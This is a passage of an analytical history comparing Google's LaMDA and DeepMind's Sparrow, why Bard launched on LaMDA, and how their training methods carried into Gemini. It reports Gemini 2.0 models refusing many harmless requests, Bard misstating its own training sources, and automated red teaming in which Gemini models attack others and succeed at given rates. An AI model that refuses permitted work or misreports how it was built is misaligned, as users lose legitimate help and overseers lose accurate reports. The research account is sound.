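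In *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, Fulterer (2023) interviewed Hassabis for the Swiss newspaper NZZ during the World Economic Forum in Davos. She wrote that it was now up to him and his staff to release Google's competitor to ChatGPT. When she asked how soon people could try it, Hassabis replied (in a machine translation from the German) that they were considering what "our product" must be able to do before it went public, and that they could perhaps begin with a beta version. He indicated that the product should draw on Google's database of organised knowledge, and Fulterer added that it should be able to cite sources.

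Fulterer's article is the best evidence that DeepMind might have supplied Google's answer to ChatGPT, but it is not strong evidence. Fulterer was the one who suggested that DeepMind had this role. Hassabis didn't correct her, but "our product" could have meant a joint project or one of Google's own. He did not mention Sparrow by name in the interview.

The English version of the interview is dated 6 February 2023. On the same day, Pichai (2023) announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* and said it ran on LaMDA. Google was opening it to "trusted testers" first and planned to offer it to the public in the coming weeks. Pichai did not mention Sparrow. He named DeepMind once, in a sentence crediting it and Google AI with advancing the state of the art.

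On 2 March Axios reported that DeepMind would release Sparrow more widely that year, and listed Bard separately as a chatbot from Google. This was firmer than in January, when DeepMind had only been "considering" a private beta. But Axios attributed the plan to what Hassabis had told Time, so its report isn't independent confirmation. It does show that a journalist who interviewed Hassabis almost a month after the Bard announcement still expected Sparrow to be released. Axios also wrote that DeepMind was developing Sparrow's ability to cite references.

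Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, 111 days after the release of ChatGPT. According to Ynet's *AI wars*, people had to join a waiting list, and most of the early users were in the United States and Britain.

### What Google's stated reason explains

Pichai's announcement is the only document from the period that gives a technical reason for the choice. He wrote that Google would start with a "lightweight model version of LaMDA", which needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more people and collect more feedback. Google would combine this feedback with its own testing to check Bard's quality, safety and groundedness.

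Pichai was comparing a small LaMDA with a large one. His reasons for using the smaller model would also have supported a small version of Sparrow, so they don't explain why Google chose LaMDA.

Cost could still have favoured LaMDA if Google compared the models that were actually available. Google didn't disclose the size of Bard's first model, but its researchers had described LaMDA models with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters, while the published Sparrow had 70 billion. The computing power a model needs for each word is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA would need about a ninth as much as Sparrow, and the full LaMDA about twice as much. Choosing a small model would therefore have saved Google a great deal. Choosing LaMDA's training method would not, because the reinforcement learning used to train Sparrow adds no cost once a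 chatbot is in use.

DeepMind could have built a smaller Sparrow, but it would have taken time. DeepMind would have had to fine-tune a smaller base model, repeat the reinforcement learning, and probably collect new ratings, since a smaller model makes different mistakes. Cost is therefore a good argument for LaMDA only if Google was in a hurry.

### LaMDA as Google's own model

The most natural explanation for Google's choice is that it controlled LaMDA, Bard and its search engine, and could combine them without another company's research project. Pichai's announcement offers some support for this. As examples of Google's newest AI technology, he listed LaMDA, the language model PaLM, the image generator Imagen and the music generator MusicLM, all developed by Google's own researchers. He also promised outside developers access to Google's language models, starting with LaMDA the following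 month. Google was thus making LaMDA the starting point for several products, as one would expect if LaMDA was already its default chatbot model, whether or not anyone had considered Sparrow.

Google also owned PaLM, which The Decoder counted among the more powerful models Google had in reserve, so ownership alone can't explain the choice of LaMDA. LaMDA had the further advantages that Google had trained it specifically for conversation and that members of the public had used it in AI Test Kitchen. Pichai did not mention AI Test Kitchen in his announcement, so its importance to the decision is a guess. The app's chat about dogs also reveals little about how people will use a chatbot that answers any question. Still, it would make sense for a company short of time to start with the model it had already put into an app.

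DeepMind, on the other hand, was less closely tied to Google's products. Fortune (2023) wrote on 20 April that people inside the company typically saw it as a group working on ideas that might have no direct use in those products. Fortune (2025) similarly wrote that DeepMind had spent several years on research in areas such as protein folding, which won a Nobel prize and led to new commercial strategies but contributed little to Google's profits.

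The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had also tried unsuccessfully to negotiate more autonomy from Google, including a legal structure to prevent a single company from controlling powerful AI that DeepMind developed. When Time asked Hassabis about this in 2023, he declined to discuss "past speculation" and said that much of it was very inaccurate. Ynet, citing The Information, described "years of hostility" between Google and DeepMind, mostly over ethical oversight. If relations were that bad, the people building Bard had a good reason not to depend on DeepMind. But Ynet's account was secondhand and concerned Gemini, a later joint project.

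Evidence also suggests that DeepMind's separate status was not a serious obstacle. The Decoder described DeepMind as a research institute whose technology Google regularly built into consumer products, and Sparrow itself relied on Google Search. In February 2023, the month of the Bard announcement, Alphabet said that it would count DeepMind among its corporate costs from that year on, so it was already drawing DeepMind closer. Pichai ran both Alphabet and Google and could presumably have asked DeepMind for Sparrow. Google's ownership of LaMDA made it the easy choice, but nothing in the public record suggests that Google could not have used Sparrow.

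### The hurry to launch

Pichai announced Bard 68 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The week before, he had promised on Alphabet's quarterly earnings call that the public would get Google's latest AI "very soon". Search Engine Land called Bard's debut "rushed" and said it had hurt Google's reputation.

OpenAI may have been rushing as well. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily after hearing a false rumour that its rival Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. The reviewer adds that AI companies had until then seemed fairly cautious about releasing new models. If so, Google had planned on its competitors holding back too, and had to revise its plans within weeks.

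The hurry helps to explain the choice because it made small practical differences decisive. In a year, Google could have built a smaller Sparrow, tested it on the public and worked out how to run another company's chatbot inside its own product. It had ten weeks, so each of these jobs was a reason to use LaMDA instead. The evidence that Google hurried is better than the evidence that this led it to choose LaMDA. The press reported a "code red" and the dates of the two launches are public, but neither shows that anyone at Google proposed Sparrow and rejected it as too slow.

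### DeepMind's caution and Sparrow's readiness

Hassabis urged caution in every interview he gave that winter. In Davos he pointed out that ChatGPT sometimes gives wrong answers. He said this was no problem in a chatbot meant for entertainment, but asked how many mistakes people would tolerate in medical advice. He added that developers can't fully test a system that learns, so eliminating all errors would be very difficult.

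Training had not reduced how often Sparrow broke its rule against giving medical advice. Hassabis did not connect his remark with Sparrow, but a laboratory worried about medical mistakes had reason to hold the chatbot back.

However, Google was cautious too. Its executives had been blocking LaMDA for years, and in December Pichai and Dean were still warning staff about the risks of moving too fast. Hassabis was open to letting people try a chatbot in 2023, and his private beta would have resembled the first stage of Bard, which Google opened only to trusted testers. The two companies had similar worries, but Google overcame them sooner. It also had more to lose by waiting, because ChatGPT directly threatened its search business.

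DeepMind may also not have expected a race to release chatbots. According to the publisher's description of Mallaby's *The infinity machine* (2026), DeepMind never saw large language models as the only path to human-level AI, and ChatGPT therefore left it "blindsided". Hassabis similarly told Fulterer at the time that users' reaction to ChatGPT had surprised him, since he already knew such systems, and that his "research soul" was a bit disappointed that brute force worked best. A laboratory with these priorities would probably not have had a chatbot ready to launch, however good its research was.

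Sparrow's developers didn't think it was ready. Glaese and colleagues listed the remaining work in the conclusion of their paper. Experts and the people affected by such a chatbot would have to help find and improve its rules. The chatbot would need to reason through problems in several steps, leaving a record that people could check. Debate between AI systems might help raters notice broken rules, and cognitive scientists would have to study how all of this worked with real people.

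Much of this list is a research programme that DeepMind could have launched a chatbot without finishing, but the rules are a more practical matter. DeepMind's 23 rules were enough for an experiment in which raters tried to make Sparrow break them one at a time. A public service in many countries raises problems its designers did not foresee, and the Rule RM has not learned to recognise kinds of harm that no rule covers.

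LaMDA was unfinished too, and its safety labels also depended on objectives that a small group had written in advance. Sparrow's unfinished state would be a strong reason to prefer LaMDA only if LaMDA had been clearly closer to release, and AI Test Kitchen suggests that it was. But both companies kept working on their chatbots after publishing the papers, so the published versions are an imperfect guide to what either company had in January 2023.

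### Whether LaMDA and Sparrow ever competed

No one has published a comparison of LaMDA and Sparrow. Google and DeepMind may have compared the two chatbots privately in the winter of 2022–23, but neither has said so.

Journalists at the time did not describe LaMDA and Sparrow as competing for the same role. The Independent called Sparrow a rival to ChatGPT, The Decoder saw it as a possible way for Google to compete with OpenAI, and Axios expected it to follow Bard. The idea that LaMDA beat Sparrow makes most sense in hindsight, because Google released only one of them.

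The training methods also differed because each group built on its earlier work. In a 2023 podcast, transcribed on Podchaser, Hassabis recalled that he and his co-founders had been "big proponents of reinforcement learning" when they started DeepMind in 2010. The laboratory specialised in the technique, and its researchers used it for Sparrow. Google's researchers extended a line of work that had begun with Meena. When Google then needed a chatbot quickly, it got LaMDA's training methods along with the model, and there is no sign that it had judged them better than RLHF.

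Google and DeepMind may therefore have made two separate decisions. Google decided to build Bard on LaMDA by 6 February 2023 at the latest. DeepMind later dropped its plan to release Sparrow, sometime between Axios's report that the plan was still current and Hassabis's next interview with Time. In that period, Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and the new laboratory began to develop Gemini. A separate DeepMind chatbot had little purpose after that, but this too is an inference, because Hassabis gave no reason when he told Time, "We didn't release Sparrow in the end as a stand-alone model".

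He did say that his researchers had used what they learned from Sparrow about making a model follow rules, and had cut an error rate from 10% to 1%. He didn't define the error, so his figures can't be compared with the 8% of conversations in which raters had made Sparrow break a rule. He said the hard part was doing this without making the model less lucid, creative and fun.

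## What Bard took from the LaMDA paper

Google said that Bard ran on LaMDA, but this does not show that Google trained Bard, or filtered its answers, as the LaMDA paper describes. People used the name "LaMDA" for a group of pre-trained networks, for the method that turned those networks into a chatbot, and for the project and its team. Even Thoppilan and colleagues used it in two ways. In their paper's summary, they use it for a family of language models with up to 137 billion parameters, but in their results they use it only for the version that has been through all of their fine-tuning. They call the same network before fine-tuning "PT", for pre-trained.

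A company can reuse a network without the method described alongside it, or apply the method to a different network. Google's researchers also used networks from the LaMDA family in other work, sometimes describing them only by their size and training data. The team had also changed, since De Freitas and Shazeer had left Google.

Fine-tuning accounted for much of the performance reported in the LaMDA paper. With it, the largest LaMDA gave sensible answers 92.3% of the time. Thoppilan and colleagues estimated that a network without fine-tuning might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to do as well. Understanding how Bard related to the published system would therefore require knowing how Google fine-tuned Bard and how it processed answers before showing them.

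### Bard as it opened to the public

When Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) described its model as a "lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA" and promised newer, more capable models over time. It did not explain "optimized", which could mean that Google had made the model cheaper to run, fine-tuned it further, or both. *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2023), reprinted from MIT Technology Review, called the model a new version of LaMDA and noted that Google would share few details of how Bard worked.

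Google did not disclose the model's size. *Google Bard*, a page on the independent site LifeArchitect, gave it as 2 billion parameters, the smallest of the three sizes tested in the LaMDA paper. If this outsider's guess was right, Bard had about one sixty-eighth as many parameters as the model behind the paper's main results. According to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*, Google employees began testing a version with more parameters, nicknamed "Big Bard", in mid-March.

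Bard usually produced three versions of each answer, which Google called drafts, and users could pick one or combine them. Jack Krawczyk, a senior product director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that a single answer creates a "sense of authoritativeness" and that Google knew Bard's factual accuracy was limited. According to Android Authority, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons appeared below the answer, and a thumbs-down opened a form for reporting what was wrong. Another button, "Google it", suggested search queries and opened Google Search in a new tab.

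Google also capped the number of exchanges in a conversation. It would not disclose the limit, but SecurityInfoWatch reported that it would be quite low at first, because chatbots are more likely to go wrong in long conversations. LaMDA's design has no such cap, although one would have suited the paper's evidence. LaMDA's quality scores came from conversations of up to three turns, and its safety scores from a sample of conversations lasting five to ten turns, so neither test shows how the chatbot would behave after an hour of conversation.

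In a demonstration the day before the launch, Bard refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail or spot signs of cancer. "Bard is not a doctor," Krawczyk said. Training had failed to curb Sparrow's medical advice. One refusal in a demonstration doesn't show whether Google had solved that problem, or whether the refusal came from training, a filter or a simple block on certain topics.

The paper's headline figures, such as 73.2% groundedness, are for the 137-billion-parameter network with the full recipe. Google gave no equivalent scores for Bard in its launch posts. Even if Google had used the full recipe, Bard's smaller network would probably have scored lower, since groundedness rose with size in the paper's tests.

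### Which parts of the recipe reached Bard

*An overview of Bard* (Manyika and Hsiao, 2023) is the fullest official description of Bard, and Google revised it as the product changed. The edition of 19 October 2023 appeared five months after Google replaced LaMDA in Bard, so it is good evidence about Bard in general but weaker evidence about the version that launched in March.

| Part of the recipe | In the LaMDA paper | What Google's documents establish about Bard |
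|---|---|---|
| Quality ranking | Ranks candidate answers by predicted sensibleness, specificity and interestingness | Present by October 2023; measures of quality not given |
| Safety filter | Drops candidates with a low predicted safety score | Present by October 2023; design not given |
| Toolset | Search, calculator and translator, used to check and rewrite a draft | Open: Google said Bard drew on the web, but not how |
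| Citations | Web addresses in the answer | Something else at launch: a button leading to Google Search |
| Rater feedback | Labels and rewritten answers, used for supervised fine-tuning | Something else: RLHF, possibly alongside supervised fine-tuning |

Bard most closely resembles LaMDA in how it filters and ranks responses. According to Manyika and Hsiao, Bard drafts several responses, checks them against preset safety parameters, and re-ranks the ones that pass by quality. LaMDA did the same things in the same order. But Sparrow also generated several replies and ranked them with models trained on human judgements, so the procedure alone doesn't show that Bard used LaMDA's method. Showing that would require knowing what Bard's ranking rewarded, which Google did not disclose. LaMDA's formula gave credit for witty or unexpected answers, which are of doubtful value for practical requests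 such as a packing list.

The drafts show that Bard produced several candidates from its first day in public. They don't show whether it ranked them, because software can display three answers in the order the network wrote them. The launch version probably did filter and rank candidates, since Google had published the method a year earlier and was still using something similar in October, but no launch post confirms this.

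#### Whether Bard searched the web

Sources from the launch period contradict each other about whether Bard could look things up. In February Pichai wrote that it "draws on information from the web to provide fresh, high-quality responses". According to SecurityInfoWatch's reprint, Bard, unlike Microsoft's Bing Chat, did not look up search results and generated all its information from the model. Willison (2023), in *Don’t trust AI to talk accurately about itself*, counted Bard among the chatbots that could consult a search index. Hsiao and Collins called Bard "a direct interface to an LLM" (large language model), which does not settle the question, because a direct interface can still add search results to the model's input.

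Tests by journalists suggest that Bard used some kind of lookup. On launch day 9to5Google (2023) got Bard to summarise recent news, and Smithsonian Magazine, citing the New York Times, wrote that Bard used more up-to-date information from the web than ChatGPT, whose knowledge stopped in 2021. Training on newer text can explain how a network knows about last year's events, but it less easily explains how one could summarise this week's.

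Even if Bard searched the web, that would not mean it used LaMDA's toolset. Willison, a software developer with no inside knowledge of Bard, explained that the software usually runs a search and adds the results invisibly to the conversation, and the network then uses them to write its answer. Sparrow also searched before answering, whereas LaMDA wrote a draft first and then researched it. If Bard worked the way Willison described, it looked up facts more like Sparrow than like the version of LaMDA in the paper. The launch posts do not mention a calculator or a translator, or describe a loop in which the network checks its draft.

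#### From citations to a search button

Raters had taught LaMDA to include the URLs of the pages it relied on. On Bard's launch day, Search Engine Roundtable collected results from testers who found that some of Bard's answers had no citations. An explanation for the missing citations circulated, but it appears to have come from Bard, and chatbots are poor sources on their own design.

Bard instead had the "Google it" button, which suggested search queries. Users had to read the results and correct Bard's answer themselves, work that LaMDA's research loop had done. When Krawczyk asked for a birthday invitation in the demonstration, Bard filled in a street address for the venue, and he had to press the button to confirm that it was correct. DeepMind's complaint that LaMDA gave bare web addresses applied even more to Bard, which often gave no web address at all.

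Google changed this quickly. On 10 May it announced that Bard would cite sources for information from the web and for blocks of code taken from other projects (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Later that year it added a feature that checks a finished answer against Google Search (Search Engine Land, *Google Search can now validate responses from Bard*). This is closer to LaMDA's research step, which also comes after an answer is drafted, but the feature shows the user what Search found and doesn't rewrite the answer.

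#### Human feedback and RLHF

Bard differs most clearly from the LaMDA paper in its training. Manyika and Hsiao state that Google used RLHF to improve Bard, while the LaMDA paper describes only supervised fine-tuning.

Google seems to have used RLHF from the start. According to SecurityInfoWatch's launch-day reprint, Bard, like ChatGPT, was fine-tuned with it. The reporter had attended a demonstration at Google's London offices the day before, but the article gives no source for the claim. The day after launch, Willison also thought RLHF likely, and he mentioned that Google had apparently recruited the whole company in February to help rate answers. He thought Bard's fine-tuning still had "a long way to go".

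When Google launched Bard on LaMDA, it was probably already using RLHF, the main training technique that had set Sparrow apart from LaMDA. The launch is therefore hard to treat as a victory for supervised fine-tuning and filtering over RLHF. Google need not have borrowed the technique from Sparrow, since ChatGPT had already made it famous. Google's descriptions of Bard also mention neither of Sparrow's more unusual features, the Rule RM and the evidence shown to raters.

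Bard's design could also have supplied the data for this kind of training. A thumbs-down labels one answer, much as LaMDA's raters did. A user who picks one of three drafts makes a comparison, the kind of data used to train a preference model like Sparrow's. Hsiao and Collins presented the drafts only as a choice of starting points, so it is unclear whether Google trained on these choices. A user may pick a draft for its tone without noticing a false statement in it.

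### Errors, staff criticism and the raters

Bard's best-known mistake came before anyone outside Google's group of testers could use it. Pichai's February announcement promised that testing would hold Bard to a high standard of "groundedness in real-world information", and suggested asking it to explain discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old. In Google's own demonstration of this prompt, Bard claimed that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. According to a correction on Twitter, reproduced in TechRadar's *Confusion, errors and delays*, astronomers had taken the first such image in 2004 with a different telescope, the VLT. Google's market value fell by $100 billion overnight.

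In its launch post, Google itself pointed out another error. Asked for easy indoor plants, Bard gave the scientific name of the ZZ plant as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. A third error spread on Twitter within a day of the launch. When a user asked where Bard's training data came from, Bard included Gmail among the sources, which Google publicly denied. Willison pointed out that a search could have led Bard to the LaMDA paper, which lists the sources of the pre-training text. Half of the text came from dialogue on public forums, and the rest came from Wikipedia, programming sites and other web pages. Bard either didn't search or misreported what it found.

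These errors are weak evidence that Bard lacked LaMDA's research loop, even though one search could have exposed each of them. The full LaMDA system had the loop, and more than a quarter of its answers with factual claims still failed the groundedness test. Searching can even produce a mistake like the one about the telescope, if a network finds a page about the Webb telescope's first image of such a planet and misinterprets it as the first image by any telescope. The errors do show that Google's checks before publication were poor. Someone at Google chose the telescope answer for an advertisement, and nobody there caught the mistake in time.

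Some employees had objected to the launch. Android Authority reported second-hand that one employee found Bard giving answers about scuba diving "which would likely result in serious injury or death". People responsible for the safety and ethics of new products were reportedly told not to get in the way. According to Wikipedia, executives overruled a risk assessment by Google's AI ethics team to keep up with competitors. These reports rest largely on unnamed employees, and the versions they tested may have differed from the public one.

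If a safety filter was running when Bard gave its scuba answers, it missed advice likely to kill a diver. That would not be surprising, because few raters know how fast a diver can safely surface, and abuse is much easier to recognise. Another employee, whom Smithsonian Magazine quoted from Vox, called Bard "definitely more dull" than its rivals and knew nobody who had got it to say "unhinged things", although it did say false things and copy text word for word. Google may have prevented a scandal like that of Microsoft's Tay without solving the harder problem of plausible, harmful mistakes.

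Employees also reportedly said that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the flaws of anything called an "experiment". Hsiao and Collins used that word for Bard, and users saw it in a pop-up window. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, dismissed the label as "a PR trick" that lets large companies reach millions of customers without being accountable if something goes wrong. Early feedback was useful to Google, and it warned people that Bard would make mistakes, but that warning doesn't help a diver who can't tell which answers are wrong.

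Ratings can correct such errors only if raters have the time and knowledge to find them. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that the contractors who assessed Bard's answers, employed through companies such as Appen and Accenture, earned as little as $14 an hour and had as little as three minutes for some tasks. Their guidelines said they did not need to check facts rigorously when judging how helpful an answer was. LaMDA's raters had been given the task of researching claims, and Sparrow's had been shown evidence. A contractor with three minutes and neither of these will tend to approve an answer that sounds right, and a model trained on such approvals learns to produce answers of that kind. It is not known how much weight Google gave these ratings, and by July Bard no longer ran on LaMDA.

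### The replacement of LaMDA

Google soon planned to move Bard from LaMDA to PaLM, a larger model. It announced PaLM's successor, PaLM 2, at its developer conference on 10 May 2023, and Android Authority's *Google Bard gains a huge upgrade thanks to PaLM 2* (2023) reported that PaLM 2 powered Bard "as of today". This was 93 days after Pichai introduced Bard and 50 days after its public launch.

Google replaced the LaMDA network within two months, which supports the view that it chose LaMDA as a convenient way to start, not because it considered the network essential to a safe chatbot. The replacement is much weaker evidence about Google's view of LaMDA's methods, because Google could transfer those to the new network. When Manyika and Hsiao described Bard's filtering, ranking and RLHF in October, Bard ran on PaLM 2.

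## Which methods appear in Google's later models

On 20 April 2023, thirty days after Bard opened to the public, Alphabet merged Google Brain and DeepMind into one laboratory, Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. Fortune quoted Pichai as saying that one team "backed by the computational resources of Google" would speed up the company's progress. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told employees that they would need "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simpler decision-making.

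The new leadership came from both groups. Eli Collins, who had co-signed the Bard launch post, joined Hassabis's team as vice-president of product. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a co-author of the Sparrow paper, took charge of a new board overseeing research. Hassabis credited the two groups with advances from deep reinforcement learning to Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. He wrote that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had already been coordinating their work for some months, but he did not mention LaMDA, Bard or Sparrow.

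After the merger, a technique in a Google model could have come from either group or from a competitor. Google's technical reports describe many of the techniques it used, and their citations sometimes show where Google found them.

### Labels, preferences and reinforcement learning

PaLM 2 replaced LaMDA in Bard twenty days after the merger. The *PaLM 2 Technical Report* (Anil, Dai and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on the pre-trained network and warns readers not to confuse it with its fine-tuned versions or with Google's products, which add further processing before and after the model runs. It describes one safety measure in pre-training, in which Google added special tokens to a small share of the text to mark its toxicity, as scored by an automatic classifier, so that developers could later steer the model towards less toxic text. The main evidence for how Google trained Bard on PaLM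 2 is still the company's overview of October 2023.

*Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the family of models that succeeded PaLM 2, gives a much fuller account. Google's researchers first collected prompts typical of real use and fine-tuned the network on good answers to them. Experts wrote some of these answers and the model generated others. People revised some of the generated answers, much as LaMDA's raters had rewritten its unsupported claims.

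The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt. Raters compared answers, as Sparrow's raters had, and also gave feedback on single answers, as LaMDA's had. The researchers trained a reward model on both kinds of feedback, then used reinforcement learning to make Gemini score higher on it. As Gemini improved, its answers reached the limits of what the reward model could score accurately, so the researchers collected more feedback and improved the reward model too.

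Like LaMDA, Gemini uses labels on single answers, but in Gemini they help to define a reward. Gemini's researchers also asked raters to compare answers because they found that, for many capabilities, this "is an easier task than demonstrating an ideal response". LaMDA's raters had the harder task whenever they had to research a claim and write a better sentence.

One experiment gives an idea of what reinforcement learning added. Raters compared a version of Gemini Pro with supervised fine-tuning only to one that also had RLHF, using questions about images. The version with RLHF scored +0.22 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where zero means no preference. Raters clearly preferred it, but the experiment covered only questions about images and did not measure safety.

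The researchers also compared Gemini Pro with Bard as it ran on PaLM 2 in September 2023. Raters preferred Gemini's answers to programming questions by 0.19 points on the same scale. In a separate test in five languages, Gemini led an older Bard by 0.10 to 0.17 points. These comparisons can't show whether the new training helped, because Google changed the underlying network at the same time.

By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google was using more computing power for reinforcement learning and had added "verifiable rewards", which don't depend on anyone's opinion. These suit tasks with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. The researchers attributed the gain to several factors,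 including better data, more computing power and new algorithms. LMArena measures what people prefer, which is much the same thing that a preference reward model is used to train a chatbot to produce, so a higher score there is not evidence that the answers are more accurate.

### Written policies and the Critic

Sparrow's researchers showed raters one written rule at a time and trained the Rule RM on their judgments. Google's researchers also used written policies to train Gemini, but a language model did much of the work of applying them.

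For the first Gemini models, Google's researchers listed about 20 types of harm and collected prompts likely to provoke each. Policy experts and engineers wrote some of the prompts, and language models generated others. To produce safe answers for supervised fine-tuning, the researchers put versions of Google's content policy into a model's instructions and had it revise draft answers and choose between candidates. For a question about an election, for example, the instructions would encourage the model not to take sides. The researchers called these texts "constitutions" and described the procedure as loosely inspired by *Constitutional AI*, a method the AI company Anthropic published in December 2022. People also wrote safe answers and compared answers to harmful prompts for the reward model.

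According to the *Gemini* report, one difficulty was that new kinds of harmful prompt kept appearing. A model fine-tuned on examples of one kind may not recognise the next. The researchers had some success training the model to reason about the policies themselves instead of matching new prompts to old examples.

Google illustrated the progress from Bard on PaLM 2 to Gemini with a request for a credible-looking web page saying that the Earth is flat. Bard on PaLM 2 wrote the page, which described a wall of ice around the edge of the disc. Gemini's reply described the project as "ethically questionable", recommended scientific sources, and suggested clear disclaimers if the page was satire. Google presented this reply as both safer and more helpful, though it might be less helpful to a novelist who needed the page as a prop.

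Later models had this problem on a larger scale. In automated tests with English text, violations of Google's policies fell by 12.7% from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the score for helpfulness and following instructions also fell, by 13.2%. The researchers acknowledged that the 2.0 models refused a wide variety of harmless requests, and they made reducing such refusals a priority for Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.8% higher on helpfulness than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its policy violations in English fell by only 0.9%.

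The closest counterpart to Sparrow's Rule RM is the Critic, which Google described in *Gemini 2.5*. The Critic is a language model instructed to grade answers against a written rubric. During reinforcement learning, Gemini's reward combined the Critic's grades with scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. Google calls this reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback. Sparrow's training similarly combined its two kinds of reward model.

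The Rule RM learned to apply rules from thousands of raters' judgements, but the Critic needs no such data. If Google's engineers find the Critic too lenient, they can rewrite its rubric and test the change without raters. This makes rules much easier to add and correct, but it also removes a check, because the rubric's meaning in a particular case now depends on a model's interpretation. If the Critic consistently misinterprets a rule, reinforcement learning will train Gemini to make the same mistake, and people will find out only if they look at the results.

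#### Judging one requirement at a time

Google's researchers still asked people to judge requirements separately in some tests. In one, raters checked whether Gemini had followed each instruction in prompts that contained up to dozens of them. Gemini Advanced, the version with the largest model, followed 87.4% of the instructions but followed every instruction in only 54.1% of prompts. A rater giving one overall verdict could easily miss a single ignored instruction. Sparrow's researchers broke good behaviour into rules partly for this reason. However, Google's test covered users' instructions, and the researchers presented it as an evaluation, not as a source of training data.

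#### Automated probing

Models have also taken over part of the adversarial probing from people. In Google's automated red teaming, Gemini models act as attackers and try to get a bad answer out of the model under test, while other Gemini models judge whether they succeeded. The attackers refine their attempts using these judgments as a reward. The system can produce thousands of useful examples an hour, far more than a group of raters could. In these tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro broke the policy on dangerous content 43.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.3%. These rates are not comparable with Sparrow's 8%, because the attackers, rules and judges were all different.

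People still help set the targets. Policy experts write guidelines for the judges, and humans review further guidelines that Gemini generates. Specialist teams outside the development group also probe each model by hand.

#### Medical advice

Google's rules also changed, as its policy on medical advice shows. DeepMind had forbidden Sparrow to give medical advice, with little success. For the first Gemini models, Google listed "ungrounded medical advice" as a type of harm, and after testing the Ultra and Pro models it identified medical advice and harassment as areas with particular room for improvement. By Gemini 2.5, the policy prohibited only medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) repeats this wording. The policy for Gemini 4 is much the same, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi's review of the documents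 that Google published with the model.

The newer rule makes for a more useful chatbot, but breaches of it are harder to spot. Anyone can see whether a reply contains medical advice, but a rater has to know the consensus or look it up to tell whether the advice contradicts it.

### Search, sources and checking

The first Gemini models called tools by writing short pieces of code. The software ran the code and returned the result, and the model could then call another tool or write its answer. LaMDA had used a similar loop, but it wrote its tool calls in plain text and had only three tools.

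Google measured the benefit of tools by fine-tuning one copy of an early version of Gemini Pro to use programming and search, then comparing it with a copy that had no tools. On Natural Questions, the collection of search queries that DeepMind had used to test GopherCite, tools raised the score from 59.0% to 68.0%. On Realtime QA, a set of questions about current events, they raised it from 39.2% to 70.8%. We would expect the larger gain on current events if the main weakness of a network's memory is that it goes out of date.

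Google describes Gemini 2.0 as its first model family trained to call tools such as Google Search "natively". Gemini 2.5 can alternate between searching and reasoning, using what it has found to write more detailed queries that fill gaps or check its answer. This is closer to LaMDA's research loop than to Sparrow's use of single text fragments. But Gemini 2.5 learned to do this partly through reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, while LaMDA learned only by imitating raters.

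Google also tests whether Gemini keeps to its sources. In December 2024 it released FACTS Grounding, a benchmark for answers based on documents the user supplies. "Grounding" here is narrower than groundedness in the LaMDA paper, where raters could consult any authoritative source. A model can score well by repeating a document's mistake, so Google separately tests factual knowledge with questions the model must answer from memory.

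The Gemini app kept the double-check feature that Google had added to Bard. When a user presses the double-check button, the app searches for statements from the finished answer. It highlights a statement in green if Google Search finds similar content, and in orange if it finds something different or nothing relevant. Because the app searches after Gemini has answered, a linked page need not be where the information came from. GopherCite's quotes had the same limitation. The feature gives users some help with checking, and it can find evidence against an answer, which neither GopherCite nor Sparrow was designed to look for.

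Google's accounts of Gemini's training don't mention showing raters the evidence next to each reply, which was the part of Sparrow's design that mattered most for oversight. Google's researchers wrote that raters gave feedback on factuality, among other criteria, but didn't explain how raters checked the facts. The raters may have seen Gemini's sources, searched for themselves or relied on what they already knew. These methods would produce quite different reward models.

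### Safety filters

Google still uses safety filters outside the model, at least in its products. For the first Gemini models, researchers tested content safety with these filters off to find out how safe the model was by itself. Business customers using Gemini through Google's cloud service got filters with preset thresholds by default. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google lists "safety filtering" as a product-level measure, separate from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

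Google has not explained whether Gemini scores its own answers, as LaMDA did, or whether it writes several candidates for the software to choose from. A filter could equally be a separate classifier that blocks a single finished answer. Adding a filter to a trained model is also too common a method to attribute to LaMDA.

Filtering has a clearer parallel in how Google prepared training data for its later models. Google removed harmful material from Gemini's pre-training text, as LaMDA's researchers had done with dialogue. For Gemini 2.5, it removed only text that violated the strictest policies. Google also lists "conditional pre-training" among its safety measures for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but doesn't explain the term. It may be a later form of the toxicity markers used in PaLM 2.

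### Where disclosure stops

DeepMind published all 23 of Sparrow's rules, with the sources it consulted for each. For Gemini, Google has published the headings of its safety policies with short examples, but not the "constitutions" or the rubrics that the Critic applies. Outsiders can therefore learn that hate speech is forbidden, but not how the Critic classifies borderline cases, such as whether a bitter joke about a politician counts as hate speech.

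Google has also sometimes been slow to publish. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a short document on a model's design, testing and limitations, despite having promised governments that it would disclose such information. A spokesperson had said a week earlier that the card was "forthcoming". The technical report that describes the Critic came out later that year.

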